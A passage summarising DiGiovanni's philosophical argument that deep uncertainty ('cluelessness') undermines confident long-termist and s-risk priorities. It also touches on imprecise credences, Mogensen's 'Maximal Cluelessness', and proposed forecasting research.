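DiGiovanni holds that we can't ignore the argument even if no intervention passes. The case for ignoring it is that if it is correct, no action is better than any other, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. He answers that an indeterminate value is different from a value of zero. Suppose we give 90% weight to an analysis on which an intervention is worth between −35 and +40, and 10% to one on which it is worth exactly +20. Its expected value then lies between −29.5 and +38, so the hopeful analysis doesn't settle whether that value is positive.

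He finds it harder to dismiss a bet on the view that rational people should have precise credences. That view may give us reasons of a different kind, which we shouldn't simply average with the rest. But he doubts there is a neutral way to compare how much is at stake on each view. Even if we made the bet, we would still have to work out which precise credences to have.

Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" points to the same gap in theory. According to its abstract, we lack a compelling decision theory that fits a long-termist perspective without downplaying how deep our uncertainty is.

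DiGiovanni thinks we can still choose between actions based on honesty, compassion and care for the people close to us. For example, an engineer could refuse to run a cruel experiment on an AI system that might be sentient, without claiming that the refusal will reduce suffering across the universe. These reasons could lead people to some of the same projects as before, but they don't obviously make a project more urgent just because its effects might one day spread across a galaxy. Beyond this, DiGiovanni says he doesn't know what people should do.

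People who continue to work on s-risks can at least be clear about why. DiGiovanni contrasts someone who has weighed the consequences and expects their work to help with someone who has no idea whether it will help but hasn't found anything better. Both might do the same work, but he expects the person who admits to having no idea to be more open to alternatives.

He also suggests research that could be useful even to people who reject his conclusion. Researchers could test forecasting methods in fields where crucial considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which stay accurate as reversals become more common. These tests would use questions whose answers we can check, so applying the results to civilisations after superintelligence would still require a judgement about how similar the two cases are.
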